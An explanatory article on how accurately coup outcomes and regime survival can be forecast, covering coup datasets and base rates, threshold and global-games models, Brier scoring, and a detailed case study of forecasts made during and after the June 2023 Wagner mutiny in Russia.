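# How accurately experts forecast whether a regime will survive sudden elite defections

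## Coups, mutinies and defections: what is forecast and how often rulers survive

Forecasting regime survival means estimating whether a ruler, or the group around him, will still hold power on a given future date. The question becomes urgent when people inside the state turn against the regime, for instance when soldiers refuse orders or a general surrounds the presidential palace. Intelligence agencies, diplomats, journalists and professional forecasters then have hours or days to predict how the crisis will end, and much of their information is rumour or propaganda. Political scientists, working more slowly, have compiled lists of coups since the Second World War, from which one can calculate how often attempts to remove a ruler succeed. That rate is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it varies considerably depending on which events the lists include.

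### Leaders and regimes

A regime is the group and institutions that hold state power, as distinct from the individual leader. An elite defection occurs when someone whose cooperation the regime relies on, such as a commander, minister or security chief, breaks with the ruler. Resigning, fleeing the country and refusing to fire on a crowd all count, even if the defector doesn't want power.

The usual definition of a coup attempt, from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A mutiny is open disobedience by armed forces against their command, whether or not they aim to take power. Powell and Thyne excluded a revolt by some Nepalese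 police against their officers over bad food rations, because nobody had challenged the prime minister. They also excluded events in South Vietnam in December 1964, when military leaders dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians but made no move against the president.

Leader survival means that the same person still holds the top office when the forecast comes due. Regime survival means that the same group and institutions still hold state power. Either can end without the other. In November 2017 Zimbabwe's army detained Robert Mugabe, president for most of his 37 years in power. An army spokesman denied that this was a military takeover, but Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* (2017) counted it as a coup. Mugabe resigned within a week, and his party stayed in power under his former vice-president.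 Anyone who predicted that Mugabe would fall was right, but anyone who predicted that the regime would fall was wrong, probably on the same evidence.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, argue that senior officers who already belong to the political elite mostly want to rearrange the ruling coalition in their own favour, citing Hafez al-Assad's 1970 takeover in Syria as an example. Officers from outside the elite are more likely to try to overthrow the whole system, as in Egypt in 1952, when the coup led by Colonel Nasser ended the monarchy.

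The outcome in Moscow in August 1991 was the opposite of Harare's. Senior officials held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, for three days and then gave up, so Powell and Thyne record a failed coup. Gorbachev returned to office, but the Soviet state broke up by the end of the year. A usable forecast therefore has to specify who or what will fall, and by when.

### Why a few defections can decide the outcome

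An officer who hears that a coup has begun can't easily tell who is winning, and choosing the wrong side is "supremely dangerous", according to *#Reviewing Seizing Power* in The Strategy Bridge. The review covers political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of why coups succeed or fail. Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had lived through several coups, on the rebel side or the government's. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts that most of them told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They looked for the likely winner, out of self-interest and responsibility for their own soldiers.

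During a coup, each officer acts on what he expects the other officers to do, and they are guessing about him too. An unpopular group of plotters can therefore win if everyone thinks it has already won. This is why plotters head for the broadcasting station, and Singh's analysis implies that they should use their airtime to announce victory instead of explaining their cause. In the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944, expectations shifted both ways within an afternoon. While nobody knew whether Hitler was alive, many officers believed the conspirators' claim that the whole army had joined them. After Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even earlier supporters began to abandon the plot.

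Orbach, a historian of that plot, accepts the general theory but thinks Singh takes it too far. Hitler's survival mattered so much because soldiers believed in him, so ideology also plays a part. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters took a television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Plotters now find it much harder to be the only ones broadcasting. People still have reason to back the side they expect to win, but it is harder to predict which signal everyone will follow.

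If expectations drive the outcome, one defection can matter far more than the troops it brings over. In *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, Katz (2026) revisits six democratic uprisings he had compared in 2004, three of which succeeded. In those three, a few key officers defected first and larger defections followed. He attributed this less to democratic conviction than to the military's wish to avoid fighting within its own ranks. Without any military defection, even a widely popular movement could fail.

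The economist Timur Kuran worked out the arithmetic behind such cascades. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, starts from people who dislike their government and hide it. Suppose a person's private view is a number x between 0 (fully for the government) and 1 (fully for the opposition), and he expects a share S of the others to back the opposition. In Kuran's model he compares two sums:

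- backing the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- backing the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x)

The terms f and F are the social rewards of belonging to each camp, which grow with the camp's size. N is the value he puts on being honest about what he thinks. As S rises, the opposition's sum grows and the government's shrinks. He looks exactly like a loyalist until S reaches his threshold, the point at which he switches sides.

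In this invented example, two armies have ten commanders each. Each number below is how many other commanders must rebel before that commander will.

| Commander | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Army B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

In Army A, commander 1 rebels on his own and commander 2 follows him. Commander 3 will join only if three others have rebelled, so he stays put, and so does everyone after him. The revolt ends with two commanders under arrest. In Army B, commander 3 needs only two others, so he joins. That makes three rebels, which is enough for commander 4 to join, and so on up to commander 9. Only commander 10 holds out, because he needs ten others and there are only nine.

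The armies differ by one unit in one man's threshold. The average threshold is 4.7 in Army A and 4.6 in Army B, so even an honest secret poll of the officers would have shown the two armies to be almost equally discontented. Even a group with a very low average may never act. If ten commanders will each move only after one other has, their average threshold is 1, but none of them will move because none will go first.

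Kuran used this logic to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone but look inevitable afterwards, once the collapse has revealed the hidden grievances. In the first days of 1917, Lenin said in Switzerland that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. Three days before the Romanovs fell that February, the British ambassador reported "some disorders", but nothing serious. The theory doesn't imply that collapse is always imminent. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes experiments with a computer version of Kuran's model to study why such cascades are possible but rare.

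Kuran's model may not fit officers well. He wrote about mass revolutions and expressly excluded coups that merely replace one set of leaders with another. He also assumed that each person's choice is too small to affect the outcome, which is plausible for a lieutenant but much less so for the head of the presidential guard.

### What global games add

If each person joins only when everyone else does, then everyone joining and nobody joining are both self-fulfilling, and threshold models can't be used to predict which will happen. Economists address this with "global games", in which each participant has his own slightly imprecise impression of the regime's strength and joins if the regime looks weaker to him than some cutoff. Because of this imprecision, under the right conditions only one cutoff is consistent with everyone reasoning this way, which removes the ambiguity.

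Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fit such a model to data on coups. In the model, a regime of strength θ falls if the share of potential participants who join is at least θ. A regime at zero or below falls even if nobody joins, and one above 1 survives even if everyone does. In between, the outcome depends on how many join. When potential participants' private impressions of θ are almost exact, the regime falls if θ is no greater than b/(1 + b), where b is the reward for success divided by the cost of failure. Regimes up to a strength of 0.5 therefore fall if reward and cost are equal, and up to 0.75 if the reward is three times the cost.

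The model separates three things that forecasters tend to lump together: whether people want the ruler out, whether they could remove him, and how well they can judge his strength. Baker and colleagues find that income, economic growth, democracy and the age of the regime are linked mostly to whether anyone attempts a coup, and much more weakly to whether the attempt succeeds. A student project in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* found that rapid shifts predict coups better than long-run levels do, but that finding is also about attempts. So the factors that mark a country as coup-prone may be of little help in forecasting the outcome once a coup is under way. They may also help more than the estimates suggest, because the estimates for success are based on only the few hundred country-years in the sample that had a coup event, while those for whether a coup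 event occurs are based on several thousand.

When Baker and colleagues used the model to simulate a world with more reliable information, the number of coups stayed the same and their success rate hardly changed. Revolts that drew wide participation and still failed became rarer, but the sample contained only three of these, so this result is more an illustration than a finding.

The difference looks larger in their count of outcomes by breadth of participation, where 71 of 82 attempts with popular support succeeded and none of the 198 narrow ones did. The zero is largely a result of labelling, because the narrow attempts are those that the source data label as conspiracies, and a conspiracy that took power would be labelled differently. The 71 out of 82 is harder to dismiss, but if people join the side they expect to win, some of that support came because the coup was succeeding.

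Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, disagrees that numbers matter. In his model, arms, command and proximity decide a coup, and extra people make no difference. On this view, a forecaster should ignore the crowd and ask who controls the units near the palace. The failed 2016 coup in Turkey, where crowds resisted the plotters, counts against his model but may not refute it, since the plotters also failed to capture the president.

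### How often attempts succeed

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The familiar base rate for coup success is about half. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. By 2023 their list had grown to 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded, still about half.

That steady figure depends on many judgments about what counts as a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists, which gave them 2,141 candidate events, and excluded most of them. Some were insurgencies or popular protests, and for 171 they could find no evidence that anything had happened. They also excluded plots and rumours, because news agencies often miss plots and governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for arrests. They kept attempts led by civilian members of the government, because soldiers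 often join only later, when they decide whether the attempt will work. Counting only military coups would bias the list towards successes.

Other teams classify coups differently. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% excluding conspiracies and 41% including them. The Center for Systemic Peace, whose figures Pew used, also codes plots and alleged plots separately from attempts, but its definition of a coup requires a substantial change in leadership and policy. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, instead of seven.

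| Count | Period | Events | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Center for Systemic Peace, attempts only | 1946–2017 | 553 | 225 | 41% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

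The lists also keep changing. The Cline Center added 67 events in one recent update, 47 of them found by reviewing a rival dataset. Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned of substantial revisions to come.

Success rates for recent years rest on far fewer attempts than the rate for the whole period since 1950, so they vary more by chance. Powell and Thyne counted 12 successes in the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 and remarked on the plotters' recent success. Pew then reported that only a quarter of the 24 attempts between 2010 and November 2017 had succeeded, against well over half from 1946 to 1969. The long decline may well be real. Still, if the true chance had stayed at the Center for Systemic Peace's long-run 41%, six or fewer successes in 24 attempts would occur about one time in twelve. A forecaster who had moved to 67% in 2010 and then to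 25% in 2017 would mostly have been reacting to chance variation.

### Plotters choose their moment

All of these rates share a bias that better counting can't remove, because plotters wait until they think their chances are good. That is partly why coups are rare (Powell and Thyne's attempts come to about 4% of country-years). Suppose a plotter gains B if he succeeds and loses C if he fails. He should move only if his chance of success p satisfies p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p must be above C/(B + C). If B and C are equal, he needs better than even odds. If C is twice B, he needs a chance above two in three.

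Capozza argues that this is why the success rate is near one half and has barely changed while the number of attempts has fallen sharply. In his account, the rate measures how much risk plotters will accept and is almost no guide to the strength of the regimes they attack. His argument is theoretical, and other explanations could produce the same rate. Either way, the rate covers only attempts that somebody thought worth the risk, so forecasters can't use it to estimate whether a randomly chosen general would succeed.

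The base rate for coups may be a still poorer guide to unplanned revolts. A commander who rebels because the ruler is about to dismiss him has not chosen the timing. Idi Amin won from that position in Uganda in 1971, but commanders facing dismissal would probably accept worse odds than those who can wait. Mutinies over pay or rations resemble the coups on the lists even less, and the lists leave out ministers who resign or flee. These events have no agreed base rate, so forecasters argued over the right reference class during the Wagner mutiny in Russia in June 2023.

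### Who leads the attempt, and who guards the ruler

The most useful way to correct the 50% figure is to account for who leads the coup. Singh sorted plotters into generals, majors to colonels, and captains down to enlisted men. He found that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. Generals can use their connections and standing to make a coup's success look certain before it is.

Albrecht and colleagues measured a similar divide, but they grouped officers by political position instead of rank. "Elite officers" hold posts such as defence minister, chief of staff or junta member, and "combat officers" are all the rest. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their coup attempts and combat officers in 29%. The overall success rate of about one half therefore averages two quite different situations, and few coups have a chance close to that.

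But a forecaster has to know who is leading the coup, and early reports often get this wrong or leave it out. Rank alone isn't enough to distinguish elite coups from those led by combat officers. According to another scholar's data, 49 of the coups that Albrecht and colleagues attribute to combat officers had a general among the plotters, and 40 of the elite coups had none. Since 2000, combat officers have led 36 of 54 attempts. That shift alone would lower the expected success rate to about 45%, even if regimes were no stronger.

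Many rulers keep rival security forces, such as a presidential guard or a militia outside the army's chain of command, so that no single commander controls the capital. Scholars call this counterbalancing, one form of coup-proofing. Plotters must then guess what forces outside their command will do. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats retaliation by the army as a significant risk for any dictator who splits his forces, and stresses that the timing of the split matters.

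It is hard to tell from the data whether such measures make a regime safer overall. Baker and colleagues found that coup-proofing is associated with weaker regimes, and they suggest that it may be a symptom of weakness, because the rulers who feel most exposed do the most of it. A well-armed palace guard is therefore both an extra obstacle to a coup and a sign that the ruler thinks an attempt is likely.

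### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how close a probability forecast came to the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives an 80% chance that the president will be out of office within a month, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if he goes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if he stays. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

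A better reference class also improves the score. On Albrecht and colleagues' figures, a forecaster who gave every coup attempt the overall rate of 48% would average about 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%. One who gave 76% when the leader was a political insider and 29% otherwise would average about 0.20. Knowing that one fact improves the forecasts appreciably but still leaves a lot of room for error.

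Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. The score on a single question can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two analysts watch the same mutiny, and one gives the ruler a 90% chance of surviving while the other gives him 60%. If he survives, the first analyst scores 0.01 and the second 0.16, where lower is better. But if the true chance was 60%, the first analyst was overconfident and got lucky, and over many such crises he would average 0.33 against the other's 0.24.

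Even ten crises are too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten events that are really coin flips, seven or more will happen about 17% of the time, and the forecaster will look well calibrated or even too cautious. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because a hundred analysts who comment on one mutiny are all scored against the same outcome. If the mutiny happens to end the way most of them predicted, most of them will look accurate.

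## Russia, June 2023: the Wagner mutiny

On the evening of 23 June 2023, the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin launched an armed revolt against Russia's military command. He called it off a day later, when his men were about 200 km from Moscow. During the advance, a group of experienced forecasters published probabilities, and larger crowds answered related questions on public forecasting sites. The group's forecast peaked at 58%, but that was for a different question from whether Vladimir Putin would fall.

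### From Rostov to the turn back

Prigozhin led the Wagner Group, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine and filled its ranks with convicts. ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* recounts that he had ranted for months on social media against the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. On 10 June the defence ministry declared that all private military companies would have to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Putin backed the order, which meant that Wagner would be absorbed into the regular forces. Crisis Group (2023), an organisation that studies conflicts, described Prigozhin as a cornered man gambling everything. Unlike most coup plotters, he did not wait until the odds looked good.

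Pareek, Beesley and Wride (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes, report that on 23 June Prigozhin said he wanted to remove Shoigu and Gerasimov and would take his troops to Moscow. This announcement stopped short of a bid for power. On 26 June he said that he had meant to protest, not to overthrow the government. He had just made a deal with that government, which gave him a reason to play down his aims, but his second statement doesn't contradict the first.

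Overnight, Wagner occupied the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove north through Voronezh region with tanks and air-defence systems. *Russia's aborted coup, explained*, by the political-risk consultant Ian Bremmer, cites an estimate that Wagner killed 13 Russian pilots on the way. Putin went on television at 10 a.m. Moscow time and called the revolt treason. That evening Prigozhin announced that he was turning back to avoid bloodshed. Common Dreams credits mediation by Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, rather than anything Putin said or did. Under the deal, Prigozhin would move to Belarus and the Kremlin would drop the charges against him.

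### The Swift Centre's live forecasts

The Swift Centre publishes forecasts by people with strong track records, usually after weeks of work, and live forecasting was new to it. Its *Live forecasting* (2023) contains the entries for 24 June, most of them from unnamed individuals. According to its later review, *The outlook after the mutiny*, the main question was whether the revolt would have succeeded, or would still be going on, two weeks after it began. A stalemate lasting two weeks would therefore have counted as a yes, even with Putin safe in the Kremlin.

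| Time (UTC) | Forecast | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 05:44 | 35% | Rostov had fallen surprisingly fast, and there were signs of defections on Twitter |
| 06:31 | 65% | Wagner was advancing quickly and the Kremlin was taking a hard line |
| 07:07 | 75% | After Putin's speech, a quick conciliation looked unlikely |
| 07:32 | 46%, up from 45% | The army would struggle to clear Wagner out of big cities full of civilians |
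| 07:55 | 42% | Wagner had met little resistance, but most coups succeed or collapse quickly |
| 11:21 | 27% | With so much conflicting information, it was best to fall back on the base rate |
| 12:01 | 61% | Wagner was far from Moscow and lacked the media and air force, but might have hidden allies |

Two different people, who disagreed, gave the 75% and 46% figures within half an hour of each other. The seven figures average 50%.

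Some of the disagreement seems to have been about what the question meant. The 05:44 forecaster gave a 30% chance that the government would put down the revolt within two weeks, 35% that mass defections would topple it within two weeks, and 35% that the struggle would last longer. As the review describes the question, the last two should be added to make 70%, but the headline figure was 35%. The 07:32 forecaster expected a faster resolution than some colleagues because defections might soon hand Wagner victory. That is a reason for a low number only if the question was whether the fighting would continue, since a fast victory should also have counted as a yes. The 11:21 forecaster used a rate of coup success and added nothing for a stalemate. According to the review, forecasters disagreed from the start about whether this was a coup attempt and what success would mean for Wagner. The peak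 of 58% was therefore probably an average of answers to slightly different questions.

In the afternoon the forecasters turned to whether Wagner would control Moscow by the following Friday. At 14:08 one saw almost no military obstacle and described the state's response as near-total paralysis. Another wanted to wait, because the next few hours would show whether anyone would resist the convoy. At 14:31 a third expected Wagner to hold most of Moscow early in the week, reasoning that most or all of the army's mechanised brigades were in Ukraine, which left the national guard and police to defend the capital. At 15:30, when reports placed Wagner in Moscow region, another forecast rose.

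Then Prigozhin turned back. The blog dates this to 18:27 UTC, but emptywheel's *Done Cookin’* (2023) reports that his audio message was circulating by 17:31, so some of the blog's times may be an hour off. The Swift Centre paused its main question within ten minutes and began to forecast the deal. One forecaster expected Prigozhin to gain considerable influence over military operations. Another gave the deal a 55% chance of lasting two weeks and thought it would remove Shoigu and Gerasimov, based on reports in Russian state media. A third interpreted the terms more accurately, as exile for Prigozhin with few or none of his demands met, but gave the deal a 45% chance of lasting. The group judged that the deal did last two weeks.

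### Whether to start from 28% or 50%

One Swift Centre forecaster based a 27% forecast on a spreadsheet of ten years of coup attempts from a Wikipedia list. Of these, 26% had succeeded, or about 28% after the forecaster removed a few that never had a chance. Others at the Centre started from the 50% success rate in academic research. Both figures are fair summaries of their lists, which cover different periods.

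A better argument for the lower figure was that Prigozhin was an outsider. The figure almost exactly matches the success rate that Albrecht and colleagues found for officers outside the political elite. He had money, fame and an army, but as Bremmer points out, he was not an insider on Russia's security council and had no power base in Moscow. However, the mutiny may have been an armed protest over a labour contract rather than a coup attempt, and nobody has a base rate for such protests.

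Neither figure answers the Swift Centre's question by itself, because a forecaster still has to add the chance of a stalemate. Suppose that one in four unsuccessful revolts of this kind would still be going on after two weeks (a figure chosen only for illustration). Then the two starting points give:

- 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 46%
- 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The choice of base rate changes the estimate by about 16 points, and the group's peak of 58% lies between the two results. A forecaster could reach 58% without thinking Prigozhin's chances were unusually good. According to the review, many in the group stayed near the base rate, while others went higher, partly because the conflict might last for weeks and Wagner was meeting so little resistance.

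### Crowds and markets on Putin's survival

Several public platforms were running questions on whether Putin would remain president. Good Judgment Open's *Will Vladimir Putin cease to be the president of the Russian Federation* (2022), which was open to anyone, ran from November 2022 until 1 October 2023 and drew 671 forecasters. The crowd's final forecast was a 2.95% chance that he would leave office. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Vladimir Putin cease to be the president of the Russian Federation* (2023), a similar question with a deadline of 1 May 2024, drew 548 forecasters and ended at 1%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 418 people answered *On January 1, 2024, will Vladimir Putin be President of Russia?* and finished at 99.6% for yes.

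These are closing values, so they are weak evidence of how well the crowd forecast the mutiny. When a president has to survive only a few more days before a question closes, the crowd will be nearly certain that he will, whether or not it panicked months earlier. RAND's archive also charts the forecast over time, but with only one point per day, which is coarse for a revolt that began and ended within about 24 hours.

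Metaculus's scores are slightly more informative because they average the crowd's performance over the whole time a question is open. The "baseline score" at any moment is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the crowd gave to what actually happened. Certainty in the right answer earns 100 and a forecast of 50% earns 0. The question on Putin scored 88.0, the same as a constant forecast of about 92% for his survival. That is well below the crowd's final forecast of 99.6%, so at some point the crowd gave his fall a higher probability than it did at the end. The score can't show whether that was on 24 June.

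The questions that Metaculus opened during the mutiny are more informative because they lasted only a week. Metaculus' *Will the Wagner Group control a part of Moscow by July 1* (2023) had 219 forecasters, ended at 0.1% and scored 96.6. If it was open for ten hours before Wagner turned back, and the crowd then stayed between 0.1% and 1% for the rest of the week, the crowd would have to have averaged roughly 20% to 30% during those ten hours to produce that score. Both assumptions are guesses. If the estimate is about right, the Metaculus crowd thought Wagner was much less likely to succeed than did the Swift forecaster who expected it to hold most of Moscow within days, even though the Metaculus question required control of only part of the city.

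The same crowd was less sure that Prigozhin would still lead Wagner on 30 June. He did, but the score of 56.6 on Metaculus' *Will Yevgeny Prigozhin be the functional leader of the Wagner Group* (2023) is what a steady forecast of only about 74% would earn. Another 153 people forecast whether the deal would survive June in Metaculus' *Will the agreement between the Kremlin and the Wagner Group hold* (2023). It did, and their final forecast was 99%.

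People also bet real money on Polymarket, a prediction market whose contracts pay out if an event happens, so their prices serve as rough probabilities. Struct (2023), a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists a contract that paid if Putin remained president without interruption from 23 to 26 June. It attracted 137 traders and $138,000. Its last trades were at 99 cents on the dollar, which has the same weakness as the other closing values. The contract in Struct's *Will Putin remain President of Russia through 2023* (2023) was larger, at $592,000, but had only 360 traders. Struct's *Will Shoigu still be Russian Minister of Defense on July 1* (2023) records 120 traders and $26,000.

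So few people traded the contract that one anxious or confident trader could have moved the price a long way on the day of the revolt. ot.gr (2026) reports that in 2026 one anonymous trader bet close to $400,000 that Putin would be out of office by the end of that year, nearly three times the total traded on the 2023 weekend contract.

### What US intelligence knew

US agencies had far better information than any of these crowds. Bertrand, Marquardt and colleagues (2023) reported for CNN, in *US gathered detailed intelligence on Wagner chief's rebellion plans*, that American officials had an extremely detailed and accurate picture of Prigozhin's plans, including where and how Wagner would advance. The officials didn't know exactly when he would move. The sources thought the ministry's declaration of 10 June had probably prompted him to act.

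The agencies shared this intelligence only with the most senior administration officials, the eight members of Congress who receive the most sensitive material, and selected allies, including senior British officials. They didn't share it across NATO, and they kept it from Ukraine for fear that adversaries might intercept the conversations. As a result, the attack and the speed of the advance surprised some senior officials in Europe and even in Washington.

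All this comes from anonymous sources speaking two days after the event, when the agencies had good reason to want to appear well informed. Even if the sources were right about Prigozhin's plan, CNN reported no prediction from them of whether Russian units would fight, stand aside or join in, which was the main question on 24 June. Knowing the full plan would have been little help in answering it, since Prigozhin probably didn't know how the units would react either.

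### What experts said afterwards

By Monday 26 June, many analysts agreed that Putin would emerge weaker, according to DW's *Wagner Group coup* (2023). Politico's *Just How Much Trouble Is Vladimir Putin In?* includes the views of fourteen Russia experts. Some saw the beginning of the end of his rule, while others thought he could use the episode to consolidate power.

"The beginning of the end" was a popular phrase that week. Fix and Kimmage's *The Beginning of the End for Putin?*, in Foreign Affairs, posed it as a question, and AllSides' *Prigozhin’s Mutiny Is the Beginning of Putin’s End* (2023) stated it outright. Without a date, the prediction can't be wrong, because every presidency ends. The historian Stephen Kotkin's description of the regime as "hollow yet still strong", quoted in Political Wire's *Prigozhin’s Rebellion and Putin’s Fate* (2023), is similarly hard to test because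 it would have fit either a collapse or a recovery.

Most of the contributions to Journal of Democracy's *Putin Survived the Rebellion. Will He Survive What Comes Next?* were just as vague. Stoner, in *This Is Not the End of Putin's Troubles*, was certain that the war had weakened Putin's grip on Russia and that more trouble would follow. Colton, in *What Does a Humiliated Putin Mean for Russia?*, was more specific. He observed that the elites had sided with Putin once it was clear who was winning, and that ten or twelve members of the inner circle could remove him if they could agree among themselves, as the Soviet leadership had removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. But he gave no probability or deadline, so he too described how Putin might fall without forecasting that he would.

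Bremmer wrote that the likelihood of regime change remained near zero "until it happens", but that the mutiny had shown the tail risks to be fatter than people had thought. This view is sensible but nearly untestable, even with numbers attached. If he had raised the yearly chance of Putin's fall from 2% to 4%, the chance of Putin surviving the next three years would have dropped only from 94% to 88%. Putin's survival would therefore be weak evidence against the higher estimate, and telling the two rates apart would take decades of data on similar rulers. Those who said that Putin was weaker may also have been right, and his survival doesn't refute them. It does count against anyone who predicted that he would fall by a certain time.

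Speaking about the revolt on 20 July, CIA director William Burns saw "signs of weakness" and said that Russia's security services, military and decision-makers had appeared adrift for 36 hours (Michigan Public, *CIA chief*, 2023). He did not estimate how long Putin would last. In the same interview, he called Russian disaffection a once-in-a-generation opportunity to recruit spies, so he had an interest in Russians hearing that their president looked weak.

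A few people did make testable predictions. During the crisis, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What game theory predicts* (2023) that in most of the outcomes he could imagine, either Prigozhin or Putin had to die within a week. Neither man died in that time. Prigozhin died 60 days after the mutiny, so Cowen was wrong about the timing, though he had named a plausible victim. He had also warned that game theory is often wrong, and he deserves some credit for giving a deadline.

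In the same post, Cowen tended to agree with Kamil Galeev, a commentator on Russia, who had forecast on 24 June that the mutiny would fail, and that the regime would stand for a few months, then become increasingly dysfunctional and fall. Galeev based his forecast on the Kornilov affair of 1917, a general's failed revolt that left Russia's Provisional Government so weak that the Bolsheviks overthrew it about two months later. The first two predictions came true, but the regime was still standing three years later.

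International Intrigue's *Mutiny in Russia* compared Putin to Mikhail Gorbachev, who survived a coup in August 1991 but lost power within months, and said there was "a chance" that Putin wouldn't last until Christmas. That forecast has a date but no probability, so no outcome could prove it wrong either. Two forecasts about Prigozhin were correct. The same newsletter said it was hard to see how he would survive, and Bremmer went a little further, saying he would be very surprised if Prigozhin were still a free man at the end of the year.

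Doubts that Putin would fall also came quickly. Alex Brideau of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the crisis "survivable for now" in GZERO Media's *So Putin survived. Now what?*. The Quincy Institute's *Putin* argued that he was stronger than he had been ten days earlier, when he was letting the feud with Prigozhin undermine his authority. A week after the mutiny, the Los Angeles Times' *Bizarre standoff with Wagner Group's Prigozhin weakens Putin* (2023) reported that a growing number of Russia experts were warning against assuming that Putin was finished.

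Later events favoured the sceptics. In March 2024 Putin won re-election with an official 80% or more of the vote. That May he replaced Shoigu as defence minister with a civilian economist, almost eleven months after Prigozhin had demanded Shoigu's removal. Gerasimov was still chief of the general staff when Good Judgment Open's question *Will Valery Gerasimov cease to be the Chief of the General Staff* (2024) closed in November 2024. Putin was still president in July 2026, and experts were again debating how long he could last. Wikistrat's *Cracks in the Kremlin* put that question to eight specialists after a Victory Day parade without tanks. Schwartz's *Is Putin’s chokehold on Russia slipping?* quotes John Sullivan, a former US ambassador to Moscow, as saying that a civic revolt is "possible now", which he wouldn't have said a year or two earlier.

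### Scoring the forecasts

The Swift Centre kept forecasting after the mutiny, and nearly all its forecasts for the rest of 2023 have clear outcomes. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revolt succeeds or is still going after two weeks: lowest individual | 27% | No | 0.07 |
| The same: group's peak | 58% | No | 0.34 |
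| The same: highest individual | 75% | No | 0.56 |
| Shoigu and Gerasimov still in post on 24 July: first forecast | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| The same: by the end of June | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Putin president through 2023 | 91% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Another military rebellion or coup attempt in 2023 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Prigozhin alive at the end of 2023 | 83% | No | 0.69 |
| Good Judgment Open: Prigozhin stops leading Wagner, or flees, between 9 July and 8 September | 6% | Yes | 0.88 |

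Two separate groups made the two worst-scoring forecasts well after the revolt, when they had plenty of time to think. Both made much the same mistake about the same man.

Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, after the authorities had taken Wagner's Russian base and heavy weapons. According to OSW (2023), a research centre in Warsaw, the official account hinted at an accident while state propaganda also hinted that the Kremlin was behind it, which OSW interprets as deliberate intimidation.

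A month after the mutiny, the Swift Centre's forecasters reasoned mostly from Putin's interests. One thought that keeping Prigozhin alive left Putin options in Ukraine and Africa and would show the West that he honoured deals. Another was amazed that Prigozhin was still alive and doubted his longer-term prospects, but thought that Putin wouldn't want to look desperate or alienate Wagner's men. These are decent arguments, but none of the reasons quoted in the review was based on how often the leaders of failed revolts survive. During the revolt, a colleague had started from a base rate for coups.

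In Good Judgment Open's *When will Yevgeny Prigozhin either cease to be the leader* (2023), 129 people forecast when Prigozhin would lose his position. Their final forecast gave 0% to the period before 9 July, 6% to the period up to 8 September, 14% to the three months after that, and 80% to his lasting until at least 9 December. When he died, only 16 days of the second period remained, so the crowd was giving him a 6% chance of losing his position in about two weeks. At that rate, he would have had about a three in four chance of losing it within a year. The crowd clearly thought he was in some danger, so the 6% forecast was more reasonable than its score suggests. The 80% is more questionable, because it implied that the danger would soon recede.

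Bremmer and the newsletter writers did better than the forecasting crowds on this question, because they got the direction right. Their predictions were easier to make, though, since words are less precise than probabilities. "Very surprised" could mean 20% or 5%, and not being a "free man" could mean being in prison or dead.

### Whether 58% was a reasonable forecast

Most of the Swift Centre's forecasters thought afterwards that the group's forecasts were well justified by the information they had. Some felt that the probabilities had gone too high, particularly once it was clear that nobody had isolated the Russian leadership. According to the review, it is hard to call the sequence of events predictable even in hindsight.

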